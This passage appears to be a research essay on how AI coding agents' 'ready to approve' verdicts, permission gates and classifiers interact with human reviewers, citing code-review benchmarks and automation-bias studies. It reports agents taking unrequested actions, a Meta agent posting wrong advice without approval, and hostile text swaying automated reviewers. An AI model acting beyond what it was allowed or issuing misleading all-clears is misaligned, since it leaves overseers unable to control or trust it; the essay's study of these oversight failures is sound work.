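The comment on the login fix would probably pass a policy of this kind, because it reveals nothing secret to the team and doesn't trigger a merge by itself. The label might still be useful if GitHub showed it to the colleague, who would learn that the verdict depended on an outsider's text. But a label records where information came from, not whether it is correct. An agent that reads only trusted code can overlook a bug, and its all-clear will still be labeled trusted.

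The tracking also stops once the data reaches a person. In this field, "endorsement" means deliberately reclassifying untrusted data as trusted, ideally after someone has checked it. The colleague's click on "approve" works as an endorsement, and the approval doesn't record the untrusted comment that influenced it.

GitHub's agentic workflows, which run agents automatically in a repository, separate the agent's reasoning from its write actions. The agent has read-only permission and can only produce structured requests, such as "add this comment to this pull request". Whoever sets up the workflow declares in advance which kinds of request the agent may make and how many. A separate job with write permission accepts only these requests from the agent and carries out the ones that fit the declaration.

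This requires permission for comments, which is more than a plain read-only agent would require. But the declaration controls the kind of output, not its content, so a workflow that may post one comment can post either "looks ready" or "this will lock customers out".

### Why gate only actions?

There is a good case for not gating advice, because the agent's comment changes no code. The login fix can't harm anyone until somebody merges it, and merging is a write action that a person or a rule must permit. If the gate on merges is sound, a bad comment earlier in the process shouldn't matter.

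A gate on actions also works without anyone knowing why the agent went wrong. Anthropic lists four reasons for a dangerous action: the agent was overeager, it made an honest mistake, someone hijacked it, or it was pursuing a goal of its own. The defense in each case is to block the action. Advice offers no equally clear place to intervene, because almost anything an agent writes might influence somebody. If a company required approval for every comment, people would soon approve them without reading. AWS gives the same warning about sending every agent action to a human.

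Many users push back when they are asked to approve something substantial. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run a particular command, but 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work.

Some evidence suggests that gates on actions prevent harm. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The gap still suggests that a classifier can guard actions better than a person clicking through prompts.

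The defense is strongest for gates that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the change. A rule against deleting the customer database blocks the deletion no matter what the reviewing agent wrote, and so does a sandbox with no connection to that database. The defense is much weaker when the gate is a person's approval, because the agent's comment may have persuaded that person.

### What the approval rested on

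Many controls on write actions assume that somebody will check the code later. Anthropic lets Claude edit project files without consulting the classifier partly because people can review those edits through version control. When auto mode launched in March 2026, its default rules also stopped Claude from pushing code directly to the default branch because, according to the rule text Willison reproduced, this would bypass pull request review. Auto mode now allows such pushes and relies on each repository's own protections, often a required number of approvals.

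So the controls ultimately leave the responsibility to the colleague with a dozen pull requests waiting, who may approve the login fix without reading it, relying on the agent's comment or GitHub's own approval assessment. Auto mode's rule against merging a pull request that no human has approved would then no longer apply, so Claude could merge the unread fix if the user asked it to.

Auto mode may also lengthen the review queue. Anthropic reports that users who adopted it on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Part of that difference may be due to who adopts it, but each extra pull request needs review.

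Yan shows that a record of permission can prove little. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day in which it attempted 18 actions, 7 of them beyond what the user had requested. One group could set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still had to wait until the action came up. That group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action individually.

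In the group with standing rules, 148 of the unrequested actions went ahead. A person explicitly approved 133 of them, and an auditor who looked only at the log would find those properly authorized. The prompts described each action without recommending it, so the participants weren't following an agent's advice.

An incident at Meta in March 2026 shows the same problem with real advice. An engineer asked an internal AI agent to analyze a technical question that another employee had posted on a company forum. The agent posted an answer there without approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they weren't authorized to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, though its spokesperson said nobody mishandled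 user data.

Accounts differ on what kind of failure this was. In the original report, *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, Mann described an agent "taking action without approval". Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the incident by doing other checks. Both descriptions are partly right. The post was an unapproved write, and a rule requiring approval before posting might have stopped it. But an employee who had the necessary access took the step that exposed the data. If the first engineer had approved the post or passed the answer on personally, the advice would have been just as wrong, and no permission rule would have been broken.

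AWS recommends better records than most guidance does. It warns that review becomes a formality if reviewers see only the proposed action, and tells companies to store the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences where reviewers can find them. It also recommends logging the reviewer's name, decision and reasons, and the time. A company that did all this would know what information was available to the reviewer, but not how much of it they read.

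Anthropic deliberately removes Claude's explanations from its classifier's input because they might persuade the classifier to allow a bad action. AWS wants human reviewers to have the agent's reasoning because decisions are hard to make without context. Both choices make sense, but a reviewer who starts with the agent's reasoning is probably less able to disagree with it than one who starts with the code.

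AWS does gate one kind of all-clear, a rating of a request as low risk. It says a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request must not make the final decision about the request's risk, because hostile text could manipulate its answer. Fixed rules must make that decision. They can use the model's rating as an input, but must re-check it. This requirement covers only the risk ratings that the permission system itself uses, and it guards against manipulation more than ordinary error. A team could still apply the same principle to an agent that decides how many reviewers a change needs.

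An agent can cause a harmful write by influencing the person who permits it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, calls the broader problem "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" and includes it in its list of ten risks for AI agents. OWASP (2025) writes, "Confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions."

Security companies mostly treat the category as a kind of attack. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes attackers who exploit people's excessive trust in agents through deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations. The agent in the login bug case was wrong without anyone attacking the team, so a defense that looks for manipulation would find none. The defenses in PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* include explicit human confirmation, permanent logs, records of where content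 came from, and visual cues that make high-impact actions stand out. A colleague might slow down for the cues but would probably click quickly through another confirmation.

Public documents seldom show whether the person or system that validates an agent's work is independent of the agent. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, technical documents and governance frameworks on AI agents. Of these, 40 clearly described how the agent's tool use was controlled, and 37 how its activity was monitored. Only 6 were clear about where the checkpoints were, and only 4 about whether the validator was independent. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so a typical product's documentation may be vaguer, though companies may have controls they don't publish. From most of these documents, a reader couldn't tell whether a colleague had checked the login fix independently or approved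 it because the agent called it ready.

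## How often reviewing agents miss defects in benchmarks

If the colleague approves the login fix because an agent called it ready, whether a bug gets through depends mostly on how often the agent misses bugs. Benchmarks can measure this by giving agents changes with known bugs and counting how many they miss. Yang, He and colleagues built one such benchmark, CRBugBench, in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) to test whether AI is ready to both write and review code with little human supervision.

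### How CRBugBench works

Many older benchmarks score an agent by how closely its comments match those of human reviewers, so an agent gets credit for repeating their nitpicks but not for finding a bug they missed. Yang and colleagues instead used bugs that people had confirmed and fixed.

Some of these were bugs that reviewers caught before merge. To find them, the researchers searched 1.4 million discussion threads on merged pull requests for human comments that led to a fix. After filtering the threads by fixed rules, they sampled 8,639 and had a language model discard those about style, naming and other minor matters, which left 865 bugs.

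The others came to light only after merge. To find them, the researchers started from later pull requests that fixed a reported bug, looked up which earlier pull requests had last changed the corrected lines, and blamed the one responsible for most of those lines. This method can blame the wrong change, such as one that only reorganized the code, so a model checked the matches and discarded doubtful ones, leaving 689 bugs. The researchers then checked 40 random bugs from the finished collection by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected.

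They then drew 1,000 open-source tasks from 98 GitHub repositories, split about evenly between the two kinds of bug. The same process produced another 800 tasks from two very large private repositories at one company. In each task, the agent gets the repository as it stood at the time and the proposed change with its title and description, but is not told that there is a bug. It writes a list of findings, ranked by severity, and three judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google vote on whether any finding identifies the known bug. In a sample of 40 reviews, the judges' decisions agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' decisions.

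### What the best agent caught

Claude Opus 5, running in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, did best on the open-source tasks. Its score depends on how far down the list a developer reads:

| Findings read | Bugs people found before merge | Bugs people found after merge |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 48.3% | 36.2% |
| First three | 71.2% | 55.4% |
| First five | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| First ten | 86.0% | 68.6% |

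The agent's top five findings included 71.9% of the bugs overall, a miss rate of about 28%. The better agent in the earlier example had the same miss rate, which was below the 39% break-even rate even if people nearly stopped checking. But a developer who reads only the first finding learns of about 42% of the bugs. The agent also did worse on the bugs that human reviewers had let through, which are the ones people most need help finding.

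Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This counts every bug that people originally caught before merge, plus the 64.2% of the others that Opus 5 found, so it assumes that people still check as carefully once they have the agent's review. If they relied on the agent entirely, they would lose the fifth of their own catches that it missed, and the total would fall to 71.9%. That is still more than the 50% that people caught alone, but the 50% doesn't measure how good human reviewers are, because the researchers chose to include equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed before merge.

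Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private repositories. Yang and colleagues don't say whether this drop is relative or in percentage points, but it is probably in points, because the improvements they give in percent match differences in points. If Opus 5's performance fell that much, it would catch only about 46% of the bugs, though the largest drop may belong to another model.

One reason for the drop is that only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones. Finding the rest required knowledge of the project, other files or a test run. Adjusting for this difference removes only a fifth of the drop. The models may also have trained on the public repositories, perhaps including the later fixes, but they can't have seen the private code.

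Scores rose quickly during 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, caught 47.7% of the open-source bugs, so the miss rate nearly halved in the five months between its release and that of Opus 5. Newer models have come out since, and current agents may well do better. But some upgraded models missed bugs that the older model had caught, so a higher average doesn't guarantee that an agent still catches the kinds of bug a team relies on it to find.

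### What predicts a miss

Yang and colleagues estimated how features of a change and its bug affected the odds that an agent would catch the bug, holding the other features constant. An increase of one standard deviation in the size of the change (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds by 0.59, which would lower a 70% chance of catching a bug to 58%. Each additional kind of content in the change, such as tests or configuration, multiplied the odds by 0.80. A bug that was visible in the changed lines had 2.6 times the odds of being caught as one that wasn't. If an agent has a 70% chance of catching a visible bug, it has about a 47% chance of catching a comparable bug that depends on code elsewhere.

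Agents had roughly half the odds of catching a defect when the pull request was a bug fix, like the login fix, perhaps because they concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks. They had almost twice the odds of catching severe bugs as minor ones, so the earlier example, in which an agent missed most of the severe defects, may be unusually pessimistic.

The reviewing agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2% and identified the bug in only 56.2%. In most runs where they missed the bug, they had opened the right file, so a log showing that an agent read a file is weak evidence that the file has no bugs.

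The agents ran code in only 8% of their steps and spent 75% reading and searching. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often, in 9.7% of its steps, and this occasionally helped. In one task, it installed development tools and built a small test to prove that a file was missing from the finished program.

The prompt also affected how many bugs agents caught. By default, it encouraged them to report only important findings. When the researchers asked for a more comprehensive list, Claude Opus 4.8 caught nearly six percentage points more bugs for about 10% more money, though Opus 5's results barely changed. So an agent may report nothing partly because its prompt discourages minor or uncertain findings. Text inside a submission can also sway an automated reviewer, as Yang and colleagues observed in a few tasks.

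### How often "ready" is wrong

CRBugBench measures how often agents miss a known bug, but not how often a "looks ready" verdict is wrong. Every task contains a bug, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms on sound changes. The agents also list findings without giving a verdict. Opus 5 wrote about six findings per review, and the researchers didn't check whether those that didn't match the known bug were correct. Even when Opus 5 missed the bug, it probably commented on something else, which might have prompted a person to look more closely.

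The chance that an all-clear is wrong also depends on how many changes are defective in the first place. Let p be the share of changes with a defect, m the miss rate and f the share of sound changes that the agent wrongly flags. Then the chance that a cleared change is defective is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The numerator is the share of all changes that are defective and cleared, and the denominator is the share that are cleared. For the better agent in the earlier example (p = 0.10, m = 0.28, f = 0), an all-clear was wrong 3% of the time. If 30% of the changes had a defect, that would rise to 10.7%. False alarms also make all-clears less reliable, because the agent clears fewer sound changes while missing as many defective ones.

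To use the formula, a team needs both error rates, measured on verdicts. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) provide them for AI-written code in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They had ten models carry out coding requests and collected 109 pairs of implementations from each. One implementation in each pair failed hidden tests or broke something that had worked, although the model had submitted it as finished. The other implemented the same request correctly. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations and could accept, reject or abstain.

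None could reliably tell the two apart. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it accepted 77.0% of the wrong implementations and rejected 7.8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40.4% of the wrong ones, but it also rejected 58.4% of the correct ones, so it was strict without being much more discerning. This table applies the formula to Opus 5.5's error rates and to the agent in the earlier example:

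| Share of changes with a defect | Chance an all-clear is wrong: 28% missed, no false alarms | Chance an all-clear is wrong: Opus 5.5's rates in BOBA |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| 30% | 10.7% | 26.4% |

If one change in ten is defective, an acceptance at BOBA's error rates lowers the chance of a defect only from 10% to 8.5%, which hardly justifies skipping a check.

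The BOBA reviewers probably did worse than those in CRBugBench because the bugs in BOBA were harder to notice. The model that wrote the code had already missed each one, often after its own tests passed. BOBA's reviewers also had to judge the whole implementation and couldn't hedge by listing five possible problems. Their tests ran in 94–98% of reviews, so failing to run the code doesn't explain the result. But even with Opus 5.5's tests, the wrong version failed and the correct one passed in only 12.8% of pairs.

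BOBA covers only Python, mostly in small repositories, and its hidden tests may not match everything a user wants. But BOBA's bugs may be more representative for a team whose agents write most of the code than those in CRBugBench, many of which predate coding agents.

### When the same model writes and reviews

The same model may write the login fix and review it. In BOBA, three OpenAI models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of other models'. They also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations, so they were more lenient toward their own code whether or not it worked. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of others'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference between reviewing their own code and reviewing others'.

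Cuadron and Gupta had removed identifying details from the code, so the reviewers weren't reacting to an author's name. The reviewers more likely misread the request the same way twice.

*Broken by Default* (2026) is more encouraging about self-review. It gave models 89 programs that they had written and that a mathematical proof tool had shown to be vulnerable. When asked to look for security vulnerabilities, the models recognized 70 of the programs (79%) as vulnerable. A specific question may help a model find what it overlooked while writing. But every program was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%.

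Starting a new session doesn't seem to make a model much more independent of its own work. In his experiment with planted errors, Song found no significant difference between reviews in a fresh session and reviews in the conversation that had produced the work. Of the errors that two fresh reviews by the same model found between them, 52% appeared in both. The overlap was only slightly lower, at 46%, when GPT-5.4 did one of the reviews.

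CRBugBench gives a similar result for teams of reviewers. GPT-5.6 Sol alone caught 57.3% of the bugs. Merging three of its reviews raised this slightly, to 60.8%, and merging reviews from three different models did no better, at 59.8%. The extra reviews more than tripled the cost.

Models can also give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate this, since there are only a few ways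 to be wrong. Still, if three agents approve the login fix, a team shouldn't treat that as three independent checks. It could have a person look whenever any agent objects, which would keep correct objections that a majority vote might discard but produce more false alarms.

### Under-triage and over-triage

In medical triage, the two kinds of error have separate names. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than a patient needs, and works like a wrong all-clear. Over-triage means recommending more, and works like a false alarm. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, measured both for 11 models that answered patients' descriptions of their symptoms. At each point in a case, the right response was to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend an ordinary appointment or send the patient for urgent care. These are the results for three of the models, which had a short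 instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented:

| Model | Under-triage, all cases | Over-triage, all cases | Urgent cases not sent for urgent care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.9% | 21.2% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 42.8% | 11.2% | 37.3% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini Pro had similar overall scores on the benchmark, 50.3 and 46.9 out of 100, but they erred in opposite directions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest overall score, 63.4, but failed to send urgent cases for urgent care more than twice as often as GPT-5.5 did. A hospital that chose a model by its overall score could therefore end up with more of the errors it most wants to avoid. The exact rates are uncertain because only 51 of the 269 test situations were urgent. GPT-5.5 also helped create the cases and classified every model's replies, though two human reviewers agreed with 95% and 85%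 of its classifications in a sample of 120.

The short instruction could shift a model from mostly missing cases that needed professional care to mostly recommending care unnecessarily. Without the instruction, Mistral Large 3 failed to recommend care in 47.3% of the cases that needed it and recommended it in 16.3% of the cases that didn't. With the instruction, the rates were 7.5% and 43.1%. A team that changes its agent's prompt may therefore need to measure both error rates again.

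Many cases called for the models to ask a question before recommending anything. Even with the instruction, they did so in only 33.5% of those cases, and most often recommended an ordinary appointment instead. Hua and colleagues warn that premature advice can end the exchange before the patient says how severe the symptoms are or how long they have lasted.

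## Experiments on how people check after seeing an AI's verdict

Benchmarks show how many defects an agent misses. Whether a missed defect gets through depends on the people who read the agent's verdict, especially on whether they still look for problems it didn't mention. To measure this, researchers need cases with known answers, an AI that gets some of them wrong, and a comparison group that works without it. Few experiments have all three, and most that come close are from medicine.

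### Reviewers who start from an AI's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 experienced developers review small Java and Python programs in which they had planted 48 faults, from duplicated code to logic bugs. Each developer reviewed up to three programs under different conditions: from scratch, starting from a review by GPT-4, or starting from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but presented it as the AI's. They analyzed 24 reviews per condition.

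Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. Their final reviews therefore listed 11.8 issues on average, compared with 7.7 when they reviewed from scratch. But the median review found half of the planted faults with or without GPT-4's review. Two outside developers rated the planted faults as more severe than the other issues GPT-4 raised, so its review mostly added minor points.

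GPT-4's review also drew the developers towards the places it mentioned. Those who started from the review commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those who started from scratch. For one program, three developers working from scratch raised eight issues in places that only one of them had commented on, while three who started from the review raised only three such issues.

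The results give a rough estimate of how often people catch faults that an AI has missed. GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted faults on average. If developers kept all of these and ended up with 50%, they found only about 14% of the faults GPT-4 had missed. If they kept 89% of them, the same share they kept of all the issues GPT-4 raised, they found about 22%. Both figures are far below the 50% that developers found from scratch. The estimate mixes a mean with a median. GPT-4 may also have missed the harder faults, which would make the developers look worse than they were.

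Reviewers didn't save time, either. They took 42 minutes on average from scratch and 56 minutes with GPT-4's review, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even the complete list of faults didn't speed them up, probably because they had to read each comment and check it against the code.

The experiment was too small to settle how much GPT-4 helped or hurt. The estimated effect on the odds of finding a planted fault was close to zero, but the margin of error ranged from about half the odds to about double. The programs had at most 528 lines and weren't part of a larger project. Nearly all of the AI reviews raised some issues, so the developers were mostly reacting to what a critical review left out. They may react differently to "ready to approve".

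GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the finding that an AI review doesn't help people catch more serious faults is probably out of date. The best agent in CRBugBench misses 28% of defects. If reviewers treated a current agent with that miss rate exactly as these developers treated GPT-4, between 24% and 30% of defects would escape, compared with 50% without an agent. Some of those defects would still escape because the reviewers' attention had narrowed. If they searched the rest of the code as effectively as they do without an agent, only 14% to 22% would escape.

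No later experiment seems to have repeated the comparison with a modern agent, and Yang and colleagues still cited Tufano's study in October 2026 as the evidence against trusting AI reviews too much. The largest recent experiment on code reviewers instead tested whether labels describing the code's author affect reviews. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code, and varied whether the author was labeled as junior or senior and as having used AI or not. The AI label had no detectable effect, but engineers rated the same code as better and more secure when they thought a senior colleague had written it.

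A label with no information about the code can therefore change how professionals rate it, and an agent's "ready" might do the same. But neither label changed how many comments the engineers wrote, so their ratings may have changed even though they looked just as hard. Butler and colleagues didn't report how many of the planted bugs the engineers found, and no AI gave a verdict on the code.

Butler and colleagues also describe an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers thought less of engineers who used AI, but only if the reviewers hadn't adopted it themselves. Such suspicion of AI might keep people from relying too much on an agent's all-clear. Their own null result showed little sign of it at Microsoft, where 81% of the participants already used AI for code review.

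An AI's comments can also make people search better. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code with or without seeing someone else's comments. The comments helped them find certain types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. So a flag may improve the search for similar problems, even if it draws attention away from different ones.

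### Doctors with right and wrong advice

In medical experiments, researchers can usually compare each doctor's answer with the AI's, which shows who changed their mind and whether they should have. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw an AI system's answer and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own.

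The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI. Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Only one physician did worse overall.

Whether physicians took the advice depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| Situation | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
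| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept their own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The physicians had good reason to give weight to the citations. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought a citation supported the AI's answer, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians often missed this. In 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they gave up a right one.

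This is good evidence that citations are associated with accepting wrong advice, but weaker evidence that they cause it. The physicians rated the citations after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged the passages generously. Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the citations, and there were only 48 cases in which the physician was right and the AI wrong. They mention another experiment in which citations, even randomly chosen ones, made people report more trust in an AI's answers. Those participants weren't experts, but the result suggests that citations themselves have at least some effect.

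An agent that reports no problems in a code change can offer similar support for its verdict, such as an accurate list of the files it read. But when CRBugBench's agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file containing it.

The physicians also worked under better conditions than a typical code reviewer. They had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's and inspect the AI's evidence every time. A reviewer who reads "ready to approve" before opening the code has no answer of their own to defend, so they may resist bad advice less often.

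*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Unlike Chanda and colleagues, the researchers could control when the AI was wrong. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations with errors inserted for three of the six cases.

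Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 29 percentage points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the averages may include people who never read the flawed advice. If so, the effect on those who did was larger.

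The researchers assigned the errors at random, so the trial shows that wrong advice causes wrong diagnoses, even among people trained to spot it. It doesn't show that physicians would have done better with no AI, because both groups had it. It also doesn't show how much harm to expect in practice, where an AI should be wrong far less than half the time. Rarer errors could do less harm overall but more harm per error, since people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

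A trial in pathology seems more reassuring. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases twice, once with an AI's prediction and once without, in random order and at least four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it, and all eight did better with it. Pathologists with less than five years of specialist experience gained 12.5 points, and the more senior ones gained 4.4.

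Guo and colleagues also looked for automation bias. In 12 of 5,264 pairs of diagnoses (0.2%), a pathologist was right without the AI but adopted its wrong answer with it.

That figure is low mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. It gave a wrong prediction in only 120 of the 5,264 pairs, and the pathologist's final answer matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. This leaves at most 39 pairs in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist was right without it. The pathologist switched to the AI's wrong answer in 12 of these, or at least 31%. In Chanda's study, physicians switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%.

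The two groups therefore seem to have been about equally bad at resisting wrong advice, although both samples are small. The AI may not have caused some of the 12, since a pathologist who looks at a difficult slide twice, weeks apart, won't always reach the same diagnosis. The trial shows that a very accurate AI can do little harm in total, even when people accept many of its errors. If the same AI were less accurate at another hospital, the pathologists there might not notice in time to rely on it less.

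### Biased advice on who to interview

In the medical experiments, each piece of bad advice led to a demonstrably wrong answer, but a hiring recommendation can be biased without any single choice looking wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for jobs such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all with work histories of similar quality. The fifth was unqualified, which helped disguise the experiment's purpose.

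Without AI recommendations, or with recommendations that favored neither group, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the researchers simulated an AI that favored one group, participants followed it, and in some conditions favored the same group up to 90% of the time. They followed it whether the bias matched common stereotypes or contradicted them, and whether it was extreme or closer to what the researchers had measured in real models. Experience with hiring or using AI made no clear difference. Some participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant still followed them.

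Employers often rely on human review to catch this kind of bias. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025), Wilson cites a survey of organizations that use AI in hiring, four in five of which said that a person always looks at an application before they turn it down. She concludes that unless the bias is obvious, people are "perfectly willing to accept" it.

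The participants could hardly have caught the bias by checking each choice more carefully, because every shortlist could contain well-qualified people and the bias only became visible across many shortlists. A software team could have the same problem if its agent rated one group of contributors' changes as riskier than equally good changes from others, since each rating might look defensible to the person reading it.

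The design probably also made the AI's influence look stronger than it would usually be. The candidates were equally good, so participants had no strong reason to prefer one, and following the AI was an easy way to break the tie. The experiment doesn't show that people would choose a clearly worse candidate because an AI recommended him. No one was actually hired, and all the candidates were men.

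### Approving an agent's commands

The largest experiment on approvals tested how people respond to permission prompts, a more routine task. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding tasks with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

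Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

By these numbers, a tired human also adds little to a good automated check. If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Testers never saw the classifier's decisions, yet they refused about 15% of the commands it blocked and only 5% of those it missed. They were therefore less likely to catch the commands that most needed a second check. The 5% rate is uncertain because it is based on only six refusals.

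Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A long run of harmless requests may have taught them to expect another one. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If they didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

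The trial probably underestimates how careful people are with their own projects, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command couldn't destroy anything they cared about. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default. Still, low stakes alone can't easily explain a catch rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands, and the testers had some reason to be careful because they knew someone was evaluating them.

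The trial tested whether people read repetitive requests, not how they respond to an AI's opinion. The prompts didn't claim that a command was safe. The testers might have approved even more commands if an agent had added "I checked this and it's fine", but the trial didn't test that.

### Why people reject plans more often than prompts

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they read plans more critically. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks.

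These rates don't measure how carefully people read. If 3% of commands were bad and users rejected exactly those, a 3% rejection rate would be perfect. A user might also reject a plan without having found a mistake, because they changed their mind or preferred another approach. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence about attention, because users should have refused every one of those commands.

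Even so, a 39% rejection rate is hard to get unless people read at least some of the plan. They might do so because a plan usually comes once, before the work begins, when changing course is easy. It also describes what the user wanted, so they can judge it without knowing what every command does, and it contains specific proposals to disagree with. A permission prompt, by contrast, interrupts the work, concerns one small step and looks much like the prompts before it.

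An agent's verdict on a code change resembles both a plan and a permission prompt. Like a plan, it appears once per change and uses ordinary language. But a colleague with a dozen pull requests waiting sees a dozen verdicts a day, nearly all of them right, and "Ready to approve" gives them nothing specific to dispute. So people will probably treat a bare all-clear more like a permission prompt, while they may read a list of flags more like a plan. This would fit Tufano's findings, in which developers spent time on the issues GPT-4 raised and less on the lines it didn't mention. Nobody has yet tested it by showing reviewers the same judgment in both forms.

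### Better on average, worse when the AI is wrong

An AI's advice can raise people's average accuracy, reduce the effort they put in, and make them less accurate when the advice is wrong. The pathology trial found all three effects. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points, the median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds, and some pathologists changed right answers to wrong ones.

Chanda's study shows most clearly how the first two fit together. The published counts make it possible to separate the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong:

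| Decisions | Physicians right before seeing the AI's answer | Physicians right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (644) | 73% | 90% |
| AI wrong (92) | 52% | 34% |
| All (736) | 71% | 83% |

The physicians gained about 16 points when the AI was right and lost about 18 when it was wrong. Their average rose because the AI was right seven times as often as it was wrong. If they had reacted the same way to a worse AI, the gains and losses would have cancelled out if it was wrong on about 47% of questions.

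Whether this is a good result depends on the physician's role. If the goal is only to answer as many questions correctly as possible, the physicians should have deferred more. Copying the AI every time would have scored 87.5%, compared with the 82.6% they scored with its help. They stuck with a wrong answer in 61 cases where the AI was right, and followed it into an error in only 17. The pathologists also gave more than 300 wrong final diagnoses when the AI's prediction was right.

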